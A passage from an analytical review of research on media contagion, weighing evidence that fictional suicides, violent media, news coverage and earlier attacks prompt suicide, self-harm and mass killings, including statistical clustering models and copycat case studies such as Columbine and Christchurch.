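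Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019) reached a smaller estimate in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, which used data going back to 1999 and included people up to the age of 19. They looked only at April to June, when the number of posts on Twitter and Instagram showed that the public was paying attention to the series. They estimated 94 extra suicides, 13.3% more than expected (5.5% to 21.1%), with a larger percentage rise among girls than boys. They found no rise in older age groups. The increase was concentrated in a method that the series did not show, which is some evidence against direct copying, although the method it did show causes too few deaths to analyse.

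Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, argued that a trend explained most of the original result. Suicides among American males aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017, which is too much to attribute to a television series. After Romer removed a curved trend and the correlation between neighbouring months from the boys' figures, the rise in April remained, but the rise in March was just as large, and the three months after the release showed no increase. Girls had a small, statistically non-significant rise in April and no similar rise in March. Romer considered this a more believable sign of contagion than the result for boys.

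In *Formal Comment*, Bridge and colleagues replied that both of their methods already accounted for trends and seasonal variation. They pointed out that Romer had reproduced their main finding, a significant rise among boys in April. They attributed the March figure to the trailers Netflix ran throughout that month, and noted that a boy in the series also attempts suicide.

In his answer, *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, Romer called it implausible that advertising a series could have as large an effect as the series itself. Other data suggested few people had taken much notice before April. Google searches about suicide did not rise until after the release, and messages to a crisis line fell sharply soon after the release. He also objected that the forecasting method assumed a straight trend, so it would underestimate an accelerating rise.

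Romer is more convincing about March. A trailer might upset some vulnerable viewers, but it would be unlikely to do as much harm as 13 hours of drama. However, he fitted the trend to all 60 months, including those after the release, so the fitted curve would have absorbed some of any increase in suicides that the series caused in 2017. Monthly counts of a few dozen to a hundred or so deaths probably cannot settle the argument. Romer suggested using weekly counts, which would show whether the March deaths came before or after the advertising had time to have an effect.

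Felton (2023), in *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm*, looked instead at emergency visits for self-harm, which are much more common than deaths. In a large national sample of American hospitals, visits by girls aged 10 to 19 were 14% above the forecast in April 2017 (6.5% to 23%), or 1,297 extra visits. They stayed high in May and returned to normal in June. There was no such rise among boys or among men and women aged 40 to 65, whom Felton used as a check because they were less likely to watch the series or identify with the girl. Injuries by the method in the series were unusually common in April and May.

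Felton also tested the forecasting method on 61 earlier months, in which the series could have had no effect. If the method's 95% intervals were accurate, about three of those months should have fallen outside them. Seven did, including the month of Robin Williams's death, so the published interval is somewhat too narrow. But none of those months had an estimated effect as large as April 2017's.

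This is the best evidence that the series changed what some viewers or their friends did. Friends are included because Felton measured the effect of the release, not of watching. The finding does not support the estimates of deaths, because fewer than 1% of hospital visits for self-harm are fatal. Felton suggests that the findings for boys and girls are consistent because girls attempt suicide more often, while boys more often die. That explains why an effect on girls would show up in hospital visits, but it is less clear why boys' deaths would rise while their visits for self-harm did not.

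### The case against an effect of fiction

In contrast, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson concluded in a meta-analysis, *13 Reasons Why Not* (2019), that the evidence could not support the claim that fictional suicides lead to contagion. The meta-analysis combined studies of whole populations with surveys and experiments.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that Ferguson averaged very different measures together. An experiment might measure whether students feel sadder an hour after a film, while a population study counts deaths over a month. If the film leaves most people's mood unchanged but pushes a very few towards suicide, the experiment will find nothing and the death count may rise. Averaging the two results doesn't answer either question. They add that Ferguson left out several important studies and did not grade the quality of those he included. These are serious criticisms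 of the method. But Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also describe Ferguson as having concluded that fiction has no impact, which is a stronger claim than saying that the evidence fails to establish one. The weaker claim was a reasonable judgement on the studies available before *13 Reasons Why*.

Ferguson also surveyed 174 young people and their caregivers, and found that watching shows about suicide was linked to fewer symptoms of depression and had no association with suicidal thoughts. Depressed teenagers may avoid such shows, so selection could explain this result as easily as it could explain the opposite one.

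The same series may well help some viewers and harm others. The 2019 study of American suicides cites a survey of people who had "liked" *13 Reasons Why* on Facebook. Among those with earlier suicidal thoughts, about 59% reported fewer such thoughts after watching and 16.5% reported more. However, people who like a show don't fairly represent all its viewers. Romer describes a better study, which followed young Americans through the second season. Some vulnerable viewers who watched to the end were less suicidal afterwards than people who had not watched, while vulnerable viewers who stopped partway were worse off. A national count of deaths shows only the net effect.

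If the rise in girls' self-harm was real, it also changes what we should conclude from the celebrity research. The girl in *13 Reasons Why* was neither famous nor admired. Her classmates bullied and assaulted her, and few viewers had heard of the actress. Felton infers that seeing a likeness to oneself can be enough to prompt imitation. If so, a depiction of an attack might prompt imitation without making the attacker look impressive. A lonely, humiliated attacker could also be a model for a viewer who feels the same way. But a serious novel or film might portray an attacker in just this way, and none of this research followed viewers who recognised themselves in a violent character to see whether they committed violence.

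### Film audiences and assaults

For violence against other people, the best-known study outside the laboratory found the opposite effect. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2009) compared assaults across days from 1995 to 2004, using the fact that American cinemas show a very violent blockbuster on some weekends and a family comedy on others. For every additional million people who watched a violent film, violent crime between 6 p.m. and midnight fell by 1.1% to 1.3%.

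A simple comparison could mislead because rain, for example, might both fill cinemas and reduce street fighting. Dahl and DellaVigna therefore used the predicted audience for violent films that week as an instrumental variable.

In their 2008 working paper, Dahl and DellaVigna explain the evening result by noting that violent films attract people who are prone to violence and keep them in the cinema, away from places like bars where they might start fights. Crime fell by an even larger percentage between midnight and 6 a.m., after the films had ended, and they suggest this was because cinemagoers had drunk less alcohol. They estimate that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. They found no sign of an increase over the following three weeks, so the films do not seem merely to have delayed the violence.

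The working paper reports indirect evidence that the violence in the films increased crime, but by less than spending the evening at the cinema reduced it, so the finding doesn't prove that watching violence is harmless. The study measures the total effect of releasing such a film, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to prevent the release.

This offers very little reassurance about massacres. A fight outside a bar often depends on who happens to be there and how much they have drunk, so two hours somewhere else can prevent it. Someone who has planned an attack for months will not call it off because he spent Friday evening watching a film. The study also could not have detected a few additional mass killings among so many assaults. Like the suicide studies, it could not measure the effects of years of immersion in violent material.

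### Laboratory experiments and long-term studies

In a typical laboratory experiment, researchers randomly assign volunteers to a violent or non-violent film or game. They then give them a chance to be mildly unpleasant, for instance by choosing how loud a blast of noise an opponent will hear. Random assignment rules out self-selection. Dahl and DellaVigna accept that such experiments find more aggression shortly after exposure to violent media.

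These experiments are hard to apply to mass attacks because they measure a different kind of aggression. Within minutes of watching a film, a volunteer does something the experimenter has allowed, at no risk, to somebody who will not be seriously hurt. A mass attacker does something nearly everyone condemns, usually after preparation, and often expects to die or go to prison. A film that leaves people agitated for half an hour could easily affect the noise blasts without making anyone more willing to plan a killing. The experiments also assign people material they might never choose, whereas the concern about attackers is mostly about people who seek it out.

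Long-term studies cover more serious behaviour, but selection is again a problem. In the University of Michigan's *Gun deaths reach alarming high, sparking debate over media's role* (2024), the psychologist Paul Boxer describes research that followed children into adulthood. Those who often played violent games were much more likely ten years later to carry a gun, threaten someone with one, or be arrested for a weapons offence. But a child who is already aggressive, or who lives in a dangerous neighbourhood, may be more likely both to play such games and to carry a gun later.

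Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting for how aggressive each child was at the start. *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 studies that did so, with more than 17,000 young people. After the available adjustments, children who played more violent games were slightly more aggressive later. A difference of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people vary) in play was associated with a difference of about 0.08 standard deviations in physical aggression.

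Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, surveyed about 1,000 British teenagers, used official age ratings to judge how violent their games were, and asked parents or carers about the teenagers' behaviour. They fixed their analysis before seeing any results, so they could not choose whichever method gave a striking answer, and they found no association between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour. This suggests that flexible methods produced some of the earlier positive results, but the study cannot rule out a slow effect because it surveyed everyone only once.

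Even an effect as small as 0.08 might matter for very rare acts. If aggression follows a bell curve and only the most aggressive person in a million commits a massacre, making everyone 0.08 standard deviations more aggressive would raise the number of people beyond that threshold by almost half. But this calculation depends on two assumptions that the studies didn't test: that a massacre is at the far end of the scale that measures playground fights, and that games affect the most dangerous person as much as anyone else. If mass attacks depend mainly on a grievance, a plan and a wish for notoriety, a small change in general aggression might make no difference to them.

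Boxer also says that researchers know very little about how real violence on social media affects viewers. Yet that material is probably closer to a realistic generated clip of an attack than a fantasy game is.

### Works about real attacks

Nobody appears to have measured violence before and after the release of a film or game about a real massacre, or tested whether viewers became more interested in committing an attack. Some of these works have caused public arguments about imitation. Because attacks are so rare, researchers could learn more from threats against schools, or from whether viewers go on to join an attacker fandom, than from counting attacks.

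The nearest equivalent may be a study of *The Birth of a Nation*, a 1915 film that presented the founders of the Ku Klux Klan as heroes and toured the United States for five years. Desmond Ang (2023), in *The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate*, found that lynchings and race riots rose sharply when the film arrived in a county. A single national event is unlikely to have caused the increases, because the film reached counties at different times, but its distributors did not choose its destinations at random.

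This is much more direct evidence about killing than laboratory experiments can provide, and the film glorified violence in exactly the sense that matters here. But lynchers acted in groups, often with their neighbours' approval and little fear of prosecution. The film may have worked by showing hateful viewers how many others already shared their hatred. A clip praising an attacker could have a similar effect among fans of attackers, but a man who plans alone and expects the public to despise him would need a different kind of encouragement.

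## Statistics of mass killings: clustering in time and the effect of news coverage

The dates of massacres offer a more direct test of imitation than lynchings or suicides do. If news of one attack makes other people more likely to commit one, attacks should come in bursts after heavy coverage. The suicide research gives some reason to expect this, since many mass killers also intend to die. Towers and colleagues, using a broad count, found that 46% of those who carried out mass killings with firearms in the United States between 2006 and 2013 died by suicide. Researchers disagree about whether the bursts exist and whether coverage causes them, and nearly all of these researchers use American data.

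### A model in which attacks trigger attacks

Seismologists use self-exciting models to describe how an earthquake sets off aftershocks. For attacks, the model starts from a background rate of attacks that would happen anyway, and adds a contribution from each past attack that shrinks as time passes:

*expected attacks on a given day = B + n × (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …)*

B is the background rate on that day, and n is the average number of further attacks that one attack directly triggers. For each past attack, w is the share of its influence that falls on that day. Towers and colleagues assumed that this influence fades exponentially, so for an attack d days ago, w = e^(−(d−1)/T) − e^(−d/T), where T is the average delay in days. They then chose the values of n and T that made the actual attack dates most likely, and tested whether this model fitted better than one with n = 0.

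| Events in the United States | Number | Further events triggered by each (95% confidence interval) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killings with firearms, four or more deaths | 176 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.56) | 13 days |
| Mass killings without firearms | 56 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.64) | 12 days |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42) | 13 days |
| Shootings with three or more people hit but at most three deaths | 373 | 0.28 (0.00 to 0.62) | 38 days |

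Mass killings with firearms happened about once every 17 days. Under the estimates in the first row, the chance of one on any given day is about 4.2% if there has been no recent attack. It rises to about 6.4% on the day after an attack and is still about 5.0% two weeks after it. Triggered attacks come 13 days later on average, and about a third come more than two weeks later. The average is uncertain, with a confidence interval of four to 47 days.

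Triggered attacks can trigger others in turn. On average, one background attack leads to 0.30 further attacks, which lead to 0.09 more, then 0.027, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.30), or 1.43 attacks including the first. Of these, 0.43 are triggered, which is 30%. Among the 176 killings with firearms over eight years, about 53 would therefore be triggered, or between 21 and 99 using the ends of the confidence interval.

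The model does not establish that publicity caused 53 massacres, though that would be a very strong argument for restraint if it were true. The model uses only dates and has no term for an attack that merely happened sooner than it otherwise would have, so some of the 53 might have happened anyway. Towers and colleagues also had no measure of news coverage. They acknowledge that they tested for contagion "by whatever means", and that gaps or biases in the lists of attacks might have produced the pattern.

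In the data, attacks that came close together in time were not also close together on the map. We would expect this if people learn of attacks from national news, but also if something else changed the rate of killing across the whole country for a few weeks.

National news coverage is a doubtful explanation, given the types of event in the table. The school shootings killed an average of one person each. The criminologist James Alan Fox reports that nearly half of American shootings with four or more deaths are killings of family members, and that nearly a fifth have a profit motive, such as killing the witnesses to a robbery. Only 23% are public shootings with no such motive. In *The Nature, Trends, Correlates, and Prevention of Mass Public Shootings in America*, Fox (2021) therefore calls it a "dubious assumption" that all of these events received considerable coverage. The Trace (2023),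 a news outlet that covers gun violence, also reports that most mass shootings get little or no national attention, which limits how contagion could spread.

The estimate for smaller shootings, in the last row of the table, is 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, but it has a wider interval and was not statistically significant. Towers and colleagues take this as evidence that smaller shootings are less contagious, and suggest that this is because they are common and so less sensational. But the data don't show that smaller shootings are less contagious. If all four kinds of event cluster to about the same degree, whether or not they make the national news, something other than the news may be responsible.

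### The same 232 killings, analysed again

In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Lankford and Tomek (2018) took the 232 mass killings, with and without firearms, that Towers and colleagues had used and compared them with 500 simulations that assigned the same number of killings to random dates. They found no evidence of short-term contagion, but thought that copying might occur over longer periods.

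Their main test counted how many killings came within 14 days of the previous one. Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that this test was unlikely to detect contagion even if it existed. The expected share is 69% if killings occur at random and 71% if the contagion model is correct. These are close because the model predicts extra killings in the first week and then a shortage, which nearly cancel out by day 14. The actual share was 71%, but with so few killings, chance alone moves it by about three percentage points in either direction. Reliably telling 69% from 71% would take about 4,100 killings, or some 140 years of data at the rate of those years.

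The reply is right about the test, but its evidence for contagion is less decisive. Towers and colleagues compared the full distribution of gaps between killings with the predictions of a random model and a contagion model. The contagion model fitted better, mainly because more killings than expected came within a few days of the last. It also did better on 102 killings from 2014 to October 2017 that nobody had used to build it, which is a useful check because a pattern that came only from chance in the first set should not reappear in the second. However, the contagion model also let the background rate of killing drift over time, while the random model kept it constant, so some of the contagion model's advantage may come from the drift. The original 2015 test was fairer in this respect because both of its models used the drifting rate.

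King and Jacobson (2017), in *Random Acts of Violence*, examined 323 mass killings from 2006 to 2016. Within each type, such as family killings or public killings, the dates looked random, and one killing did not predict another soon after. Oddly, the dates no longer looked random when they combined the types.

Both results can't be literally true if the types are unrelated, because combining several independent random series that each have a steady rate gives another random series. One possibility is that killings of one type trigger killings of another, but it is hard to see why a robbery in one state would lead a father in another to kill his family. More likely, each type contains a faint pattern that only shows up in the larger sample. The pattern could be contagion, or a shared influence such as the season or the day of the week. (Mass killings are more common on Saturdays.)

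### How a rising trend can look like contagion

The results also depend heavily on which list of shootings researchers use. Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, fitted one model to four American lists. They estimated the amount of triggering separately for different intervals after each shooting, such as the first two weeks and the following months, rather than assuming that a shooting's influence fades exponentially. Their algorithm gives every pair of shootings a probability that the earlier one triggered the later one, uses those probabilities to re-estimate the background rate and the triggering, and repeats this until the estimates stabilize.

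| Catalogue | Shootings | What it counts | Triggered by each shooting, in total | Triggered within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | 477 | three or more people shot | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Stanford, 1999–2016 | 262 | three or more people shot | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2020 | 2,669 | four or more people shot | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| *Mother Jones*, 1999–2020 | 92 | three or more people killed, in public | 0.46 | 0.01 |

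A value of 0.90 means that each background shooting leads to 1/(1 − 0.90) = 10 shootings in all, and that nine out of ten shootings would not have happened without an earlier one. This is very hard to believe, because the catalogue includes many shootings that few people outside the area ever heard about.

The likely cause is that Boyd and Molyneux gave each catalogue a single background rate for the whole period. Suppose a country has 10 shootings a year for ten years, then 30 a year for the next ten because guns have become easier to buy. The shootings fall on random dates, and none influences another. If the fitted background rate is 10 a year, it accounts for 200 of the 400 shootings. The model will count the other 200 as triggered, because many other shootings came shortly before them. The resulting estimate is that each shooting triggers 0.5 others, when the correct number is zero.

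Shootings in the *Mother Jones* catalogue become more frequent over time, with about 40% of them in the last five of its 21 years. Part of the increase comes from a change in the rules, because according to Fox the magazine lowered its threshold from four deaths to three in 2013. Boyd and Molyneux acknowledge that a single background rate may be too simple for this catalogue, and their checks showed that the model fitted it poorly. In both the *Mother Jones* and Brady catalogues, most of the supposed triggering happened more than two weeks after the earlier shooting, as we would expect if the model were mistaking a slow trend for contagion.

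Seasons can have the same effect over shorter periods. Jetter and Walker (2018), in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings*, counted shootings by month in the Gun Violence Archive and found more than one a day from June to August, but fewer than one every two days in January. In a model with a constant background rate, triggering is the only available explanation for why several others usually follow closely after a shooting in July. Seasonal variation could account for much of the 0.59 in the archive's row, the highest two-week figure of the four.

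Towers and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by estimating the background from a running average of the shootings themselves, and by adjusting for season and day of the week where these made a clear difference. But the averaging period is hard to choose. If it is too long, a summer with many shootings looks like contagion, and if it is too short, the average rises with every real burst and hides contagion. They report that their result held up when they tried different periods. Their estimate of 0.30 is therefore more credible than Boyd and Molyneux's 0.90, although it still combines family killings, robberies and public massacres.

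### Public massacres on their own

The *Mother Jones* catalogue comes closest to the attacks people have in mind when they worry about imitation. Its estimate of 0.01 shootings triggered within two weeks amounts to about one shooting in 21 years. Other studies of public massacres also find little short-term contagion. King and Jacobson found none among public killings. A more recent paper, Hornberger, King and Jacobson's *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion* (2025), did not detect a prominent effect but found some evidence of a subtle one, according to Diouane and Silver's *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (2026). Diouane and Silver describe the evidence on contagion as a whole as mixed.

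Diouane and Silver asked whether one attacker's death or survival influences whether the next attacker dies or survives. They reasoned that an attack takes long preparation, but a man who is already prepared can decide in seconds whether to die. They divided 200 public mass shootings from 1966 to 2024 into 128 in which the attacker died at the scene and 72 in which he survived.

They estimated that each attack whose perpetrator survived triggered 0.34 attacks in which the perpetrator died (0.09 to 0.81), with an average delay of 20 days. The other links between the two types were weaker. They suggest that surviving attackers stay in the news longer because of investigations and trials, and that their imitators want the fame without the prison sentence.

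The explanation is reasonable, but the estimate is not robust. The model again assumes a constant background rate, although public mass shootings rose from about 2.3 a year before 2000 to about 5 a year afterwards, and it failed its test of fit for the full period. When Diouane and Silver analysed the years from 2000 separately, the estimate fell to 0.25 and the delay to about four days, so the trend probably accounts for some of the longer effect found for the full period.

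The way they judged significance has a further problem. They first treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated this with the data. That assumption rules out zero triggering, so none of their intervals could have included zero, whatever the dates looked like. With only 36 surviving attackers since 2000, starting from an average of 0.5 may also pull the estimate upwards.

Public massacres are too rare for these studies to detect a small effect, but a large one should be visible, because rare events seldom fall close together by chance. There were about 95 public mass shootings in the 19 years from 2000 to 2018. If the dates were random, about 18 of them would come in the two weeks after an earlier one. If each shooting triggered an average of 0.30 others, with an average delay of 13 days, there would be about 19 more, roughly doubling the number, which would be hard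 to miss. If each triggered only 0.05, there would be about three more, too few to distinguish from chance.

The results are evidence against an effect as large as 0.30 for public massacres, but they are quite consistent with an effect of 0.05. An effect of 0.05 would mean one additional public massacre about every four years, with an average of seven people killed in each.

### Using distant disasters to measure the effect of news

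Even if attacks cluster, news coverage may not be the cause. Comparing days of heavy and light coverage doesn't settle this, because shootings cause coverage and other events can influence both. The economists Jetter and Walker tried to solve this problem by using disasters abroad as an instrumental variable. If fewer shootings follow when disasters push shootings out of the news, coverage presumably causes some shootings.

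They measured the share of *ABC World News Tonight*, a half-hour programme with about eight million viewers, that went to items with "shooter" or "shooting" in the headline. This share averaged 3.7% between January 2013 and June 2016. Their instrument for this coverage was the number of deaths worldwide from extreme temperatures and wildfires on the same day and the day before. The outcome was the number of shootings in the following week, taken from the Gun Violence Archive.

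An ordinary regression found almost no relation between coverage and later shootings. In the instrumental-variable regression, each additional percentage point of coverage led to 0.83 more shootings over the next seven days. At the average level of coverage, this comes to about three shootings a week, or 55% of the total by Jetter and Walker's estimate. The effect was clearest four to ten days after the broadcast and had disappeared by about the twelfth day.

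They tested the method in several ways. If the method works, coverage should not predict shootings in the week before it, and it did not. Shootings were no rarer on days with many disaster deaths, so attackers did not seem to be avoiding those days. Leaving out disasters in the United States, where hot weather might affect violence directly, barely changed the result.

However, the instrument depends on a small number of extreme days. The highest daily value for disaster deaths is more than 200 times the average. When Jetter and Walker left out the four most extreme days, the statistic measuring the instrument's strength fell from 14 to 8, below the value of 10 that researchers usually require. The estimated effect stayed similar, at 49% of shootings, but became less precise. With so few large disasters, the estimate could change a lot if a couple of them happened to coincide with weeks when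 America had few shootings.

The size of the effect is an even greater difficulty. Taken literally, the estimate implies that an average day's programme causes three more shootings over the following week. Seven programmes would then cause 21, but the average week had only about five shootings. The estimate makes sense only if it captures several days of reduced coverage at once, which is possible because heatwaves last for days. It also can't apply to days of very heavy coverage. On the day of the San Bernardino attack in December 2015, shootings took up 96% of the programme. At 0.83 shootings per percentage point, 79 more should have followed within a week, but no day in the period had more than six.

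The 55% figure comes from using a straight-line estimate to work out what would happen if the news stopped covering shootings altogether. The San Bernardino calculation shows that we can't use the estimate this way, but it doesn't refute the idea that coverage matters, because straight-line estimates often fail at extremes. Other versions of the analysis gave results from 32% of shootings to 96% of the deaths in them, and almost nobody who studies these killings would accept that nearly all the deaths are due to the evening news.

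The choice of catalogue matters here too. The Gun Violence Archive includes gang shootings, domestic violence and fights at parties. According to Fox, nearly half of its "mass shootings" killed nobody and only 7% killed four or more people. A man who fires into a crowd after an argument is not plausibly copying a massacre he saw on television five days earlier. For coverage to cause half of these shootings, it would have to make people more violent in general. With only the shootings that killed at least four people, the estimate was 51% of the total but was no longer statistically significant.

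### The final version of the study

Jetter and Walker changed their data and instrument before publishing *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (2022), and again found that coverage leads to more mass shootings. A 2022 economics blog post with the same title describes the new method. It uses a *USA Today* catalogue of mass killings from 2006 to 2017, with 158 earthquakes, epidemics and volcanic eruptions in countries where at least 50,000 Americans live as the instrument.

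These are improvements. Earthquakes don't follow the seasons as heatwaves do, and a disaster in a country with many American residents is more likely to make the American news. The new catalogue leaves out the many shootings in which few or no people died. The effect persisted when the instrument, catalogue and period changed, which also supports it.

The estimate is still extremely large. A rise of one standard deviation in shooting news was associated with a rise of 73% of a standard deviation in the number of shootings. The catalogue has about 0.44 shootings a week. If these occurred more or less at random, the weekly count would have a standard deviation of about 0.66, and 73% of that is 0.48. A fairly ordinary increase in news would therefore more than double the weekly number of mass shootings. The effect also now lasted three to four weeks, whereas in the earlier version it disappeared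 within 12 days.

Jetter and Walker then looked at why coverage might have this effect. News about shootings did not change the overall number of murders, which counts against the idea that it makes people more violent in general. Mass shootings were no less common during events such as the Olympics or the Super Bowl, when a fame-seeker could expect less attention. But the period included only about 100 days of Olympic Games, on which we would expect about six mass shootings, so even a substantial drop could easily have escaped notice. Someone who wants lasting notoriety also might not care about getting less attention on the day.

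Mass shootings were more likely on or after the anniversaries of the deadliest earlier ones. Jetter and Walker regard this as support for contagion, since an anniversary brings an old attack back to public attention without a new event. The pattern is hard to explain by seasons or gun sales, unless the anniversaries happen to fall at times of year when shootings are already common.

But an attacker who admires an earlier one may choose the anniversary as a tribute, and might otherwise have attacked a month later. The anniversary result is therefore better evidence that old attacks influence the timing of new ones than that they increase the number.

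### Whether coverage comes before the attacks

Fox and four colleagues studied public and non-public mass shootings from 2000 to 2018 and measured coverage of the subject in 16 daily newspapers, on the Associated Press national wire and on network television. Fox reports that newspaper coverage did not rise in the month before a public shooting, but jumped afterward and then declined over about two weeks.

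If coverage caused many of the attacks, coverage should on average be higher than usual in the weeks before an attack. The team also fitted a statistical model in which shootings and coverage could each influence the other. Shootings had a strong effect on coverage, but coverage had little effect on later public shootings in the short term. Non-public shootings, most of which were killings of family members at home, showed no appreciable relation to coverage.

 

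Of these studies, this one best fits the question about massacres because it analyses public shootings separately from killings at home. Like any study of rare attacks, it could have missed a small effect. Fox adds that it does not rule out contagion through social media or copying over the long term.

Like Fox, Jetter and Walker found almost no effect with an ordinary regression. They found a large effect only when they used the instrument. For both results to be right, something must have hidden the effect in the ordinary regression by raising coverage while lowering the number of shootings, or the reverse. They suggest political tensions or a crime wave, which might crowd shootings out of the news and also make them more likely. That could happen, but it would have to happen often enough to hide the cause of half of all mass shootings. It seems more likely that the instrumental estimate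 is too high.

### Coverage of terrorist groups

Jetter (2017) had already used disaster deaths around the world as an instrument in *Terrorism and the Media*, which studied American television coverage of Al-Qaeda after the attacks of September 2001. He concluded that coverage encouraged further attacks, and reached a similar conclusion from newspaper coverage of terrorism in many countries between 1970 and 2012.

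These findings are easier to believe than the ones about mass shootings, because a terrorist organisation has members, weapons and plans ready, and publicity is one of its aims. It can respond to a week of attention by ordering an attack it had already prepared. The findings are therefore of little use as evidence about imitation, since the organisation is reacting to coverage of itself and may only be changing the date of an attack. A lone attacker who has never met anyone from the group would have to be influenced in some other way. The studies also share a weakness with the shooting research, because a few very large disasters can account for much of the result.

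### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies covered different kinds of killings. Towers and colleagues found clustering in a catalogue made up largely of family killings and robberies, while Fox found little effect of news coverage on public massacres. Both findings can be correct, since killings of all kinds may cluster because of holidays, weather or economic trouble, even if massacres don't prompt other massacres within a fortnight.

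The studies also use different time windows. Towers and colleagues estimated an average delay of 13 days, Boyd and Molyneux allowed for delays of more than a year, and Jetter and Walker found effects that lasted less than two weeks in one version of their paper and up to four weeks in the next. A longer window can capture slower influence, but it also includes more trends that only look like influence. When there are only a few attacks a year, no window can capture slow influence and also exclude those trends.

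The studies also disagree about cause. Jetter and Walker say that more coverage produces many more mass shootings, while Fox says that it has little effect in the short term. Different catalogues explain only part of this disagreement, because both sides looked at shootings with at least four deaths. Fox's result deserves more weight for public massacres, because he matches the events to the coverage they received and his result doesn't imply impossible numbers. A modest effect of coverage would be compatible with his data, and perhaps with Jetter and Walker's if their instrument overstates the effect.

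These studies offer only indirect evidence about generated depictions, because they measured dates and amounts of news, not whether anyone saw a picture or video of an attack. Network news reaches millions of people within hours, while most generated clips will reach far fewer. If a large increase in national coverage adds few massacres over the next two weeks, one more clip shown to the general public probably adds fewer still. The studies are much less reassuring about someone who returns to the same attack for years, because none of their estimates would capture an attacker who copies a massacre from the previous decade.

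## What individual attackers copied, and how copying is established

Case studies can detect this slower kind of imitation because they examine an attacker's diary, computer and clothes rather than the dates of attacks. The copying can be obvious, as it was in Finland, where a man attacked a college in Kauhajoki less than a year after another man's 2007 attack on a school in Jokela. He had visited Jokela to photograph the school, bought a gun from the same shop as the earlier attacker, changed his hair and clothes, and repeated a slogan from that attacker's shirt. The psychologist Peter Langman, in *Role Models, Contagions, and Copycats*, includes these details in a long list of attackers and the people they seem to have taken as models.

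The Kauhajoki attacker almost certainly copied the Jokela attacker. It is much less clear whether he would have killed anyone if he had never heard of Jokela. He had also taken an interest in the attacks at Columbine High School in Colorado (1999) and Virginia Tech (2007), and could have imitated those instead.

### Counts of attacks linked to Columbine

Most of the case evidence concerns Columbine, where two students attacked their own school. *Columbine Shootings' Grim Legacy* (Thomas, Levine and colleagues, 2014) reports an ABC News investigation into later attacks and threats with some tie to Columbine. *Mother Jones* magazine built a similar collection. *How the media inspires mass shooters* (Hot Air, 2015) quotes early totals from that collection, and *The Powerful Impact of Digital Media on Mass Shootings* gives later ones from Mark Follman, the reporter behind it. A psychologist and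 a sociologist published a separate count in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2019).

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, 2014 | attacks, alleged plots and serious threats against schools | at least 17 attacks and 36 plots or threats |
| *Mother Jones*, in Hot Air, 2015 | American cases in which the suspect claimed Columbine as an inspiration | at least 74 in 30 states: 21 attacks and 53 plots that police stopped |
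| Follman, two decades after Columbine | the same collection, from public records | more than 100 in 34 states |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019 | American school shootings since Columbine in which someone fired a gun | 20 of 46 attackers deliberately used Columbine as a model |

The 21 attacks in the *Mother Jones* collection killed 89 people. The 53 plots are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many would have become attacks. A school may report a teenager's boast, and the police may treat it as a plot, because the teenager mentioned Columbine. That would inflate the number of plots that seem inspired by Columbine.

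Only the *Inquirer* count shows what share of attackers used Columbine as a model, and that share is large (20 of 46). But none of the four counts had a comparison group of people who studied Columbine and never attacked anyone.

The evidence for individual cases also varies in strength. Langman links 32 later attackers to Columbine. He includes the attacker at a school in Red Lake, Minnesota, in 2005 because the attacker mentioned Columbine in a short story, but adds that nothing directly indicates that it influenced the attack.

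Outside the United States, *Mass shootings and the copycat effect* identified 21 mass shootings in nine countries between 1999 and 2022 in which the attacker copied an earlier attacker's methods. Most took place in schools.

### What they took from earlier attacks

*Different Types of Role Model Influence and Fame Seeking Among Mass Killers* (Langman, 2017) gives the best description of what attackers copy. Langman selected 32 attackers who had acknowledged a role model or a wish for fame, using their own statements and material from their computers. Many of them also appear in the separate set of 32 attackers linked to Columbine. Some chose an anniversary or an earlier attacker's birthday as the date. Others copied clothes or phrases, or travelled to the site of the earlier attack.

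Some attackers also copied tactics. According to Follman, the man who attacked Northern Illinois University in 2008 had noted how the Virginia Tech attacker trapped his victims. But Langman found that most of the killers he studied were drawn to their role models for personal reasons, such as feeling that they were alike, rather than to learn methods. He chose people who had acknowledged such influences, so we can't infer from his study how common they are among attackers in general.

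Attackers who cited the Christchurch attack copied some or all of its format, a written statement and a live broadcast. In March 2019 a far-right extremist posted a statement, then killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Six weeks later a man who attacked a synagogue in Poway, California, named him as an inspiration in an open letter and tried to broadcast his own attack. The man who attacked a shop in El Paso, Texas, that August posted a statement saying that Christchurch had inspired him but did not broadcast the killings, according to The Violence Project, a research group that studies mass shootings. The man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 posted such a statement, reusing passages from the Christchurch one, and broadcast his attack.

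These men copied the written statement more consistently than the broadcast, and they didn't copy the choice of victims. The Christchurch attacker killed Muslims, while the others targeted Jewish, Hispanic and Black people. Their shared ideology could explain why all of them attacked minorities, and they could have learned it from many other people online. An attacker also has a reason to exaggerate a famous predecessor's influence on him, since claiming that influence places him in a movement and may attract more readers.

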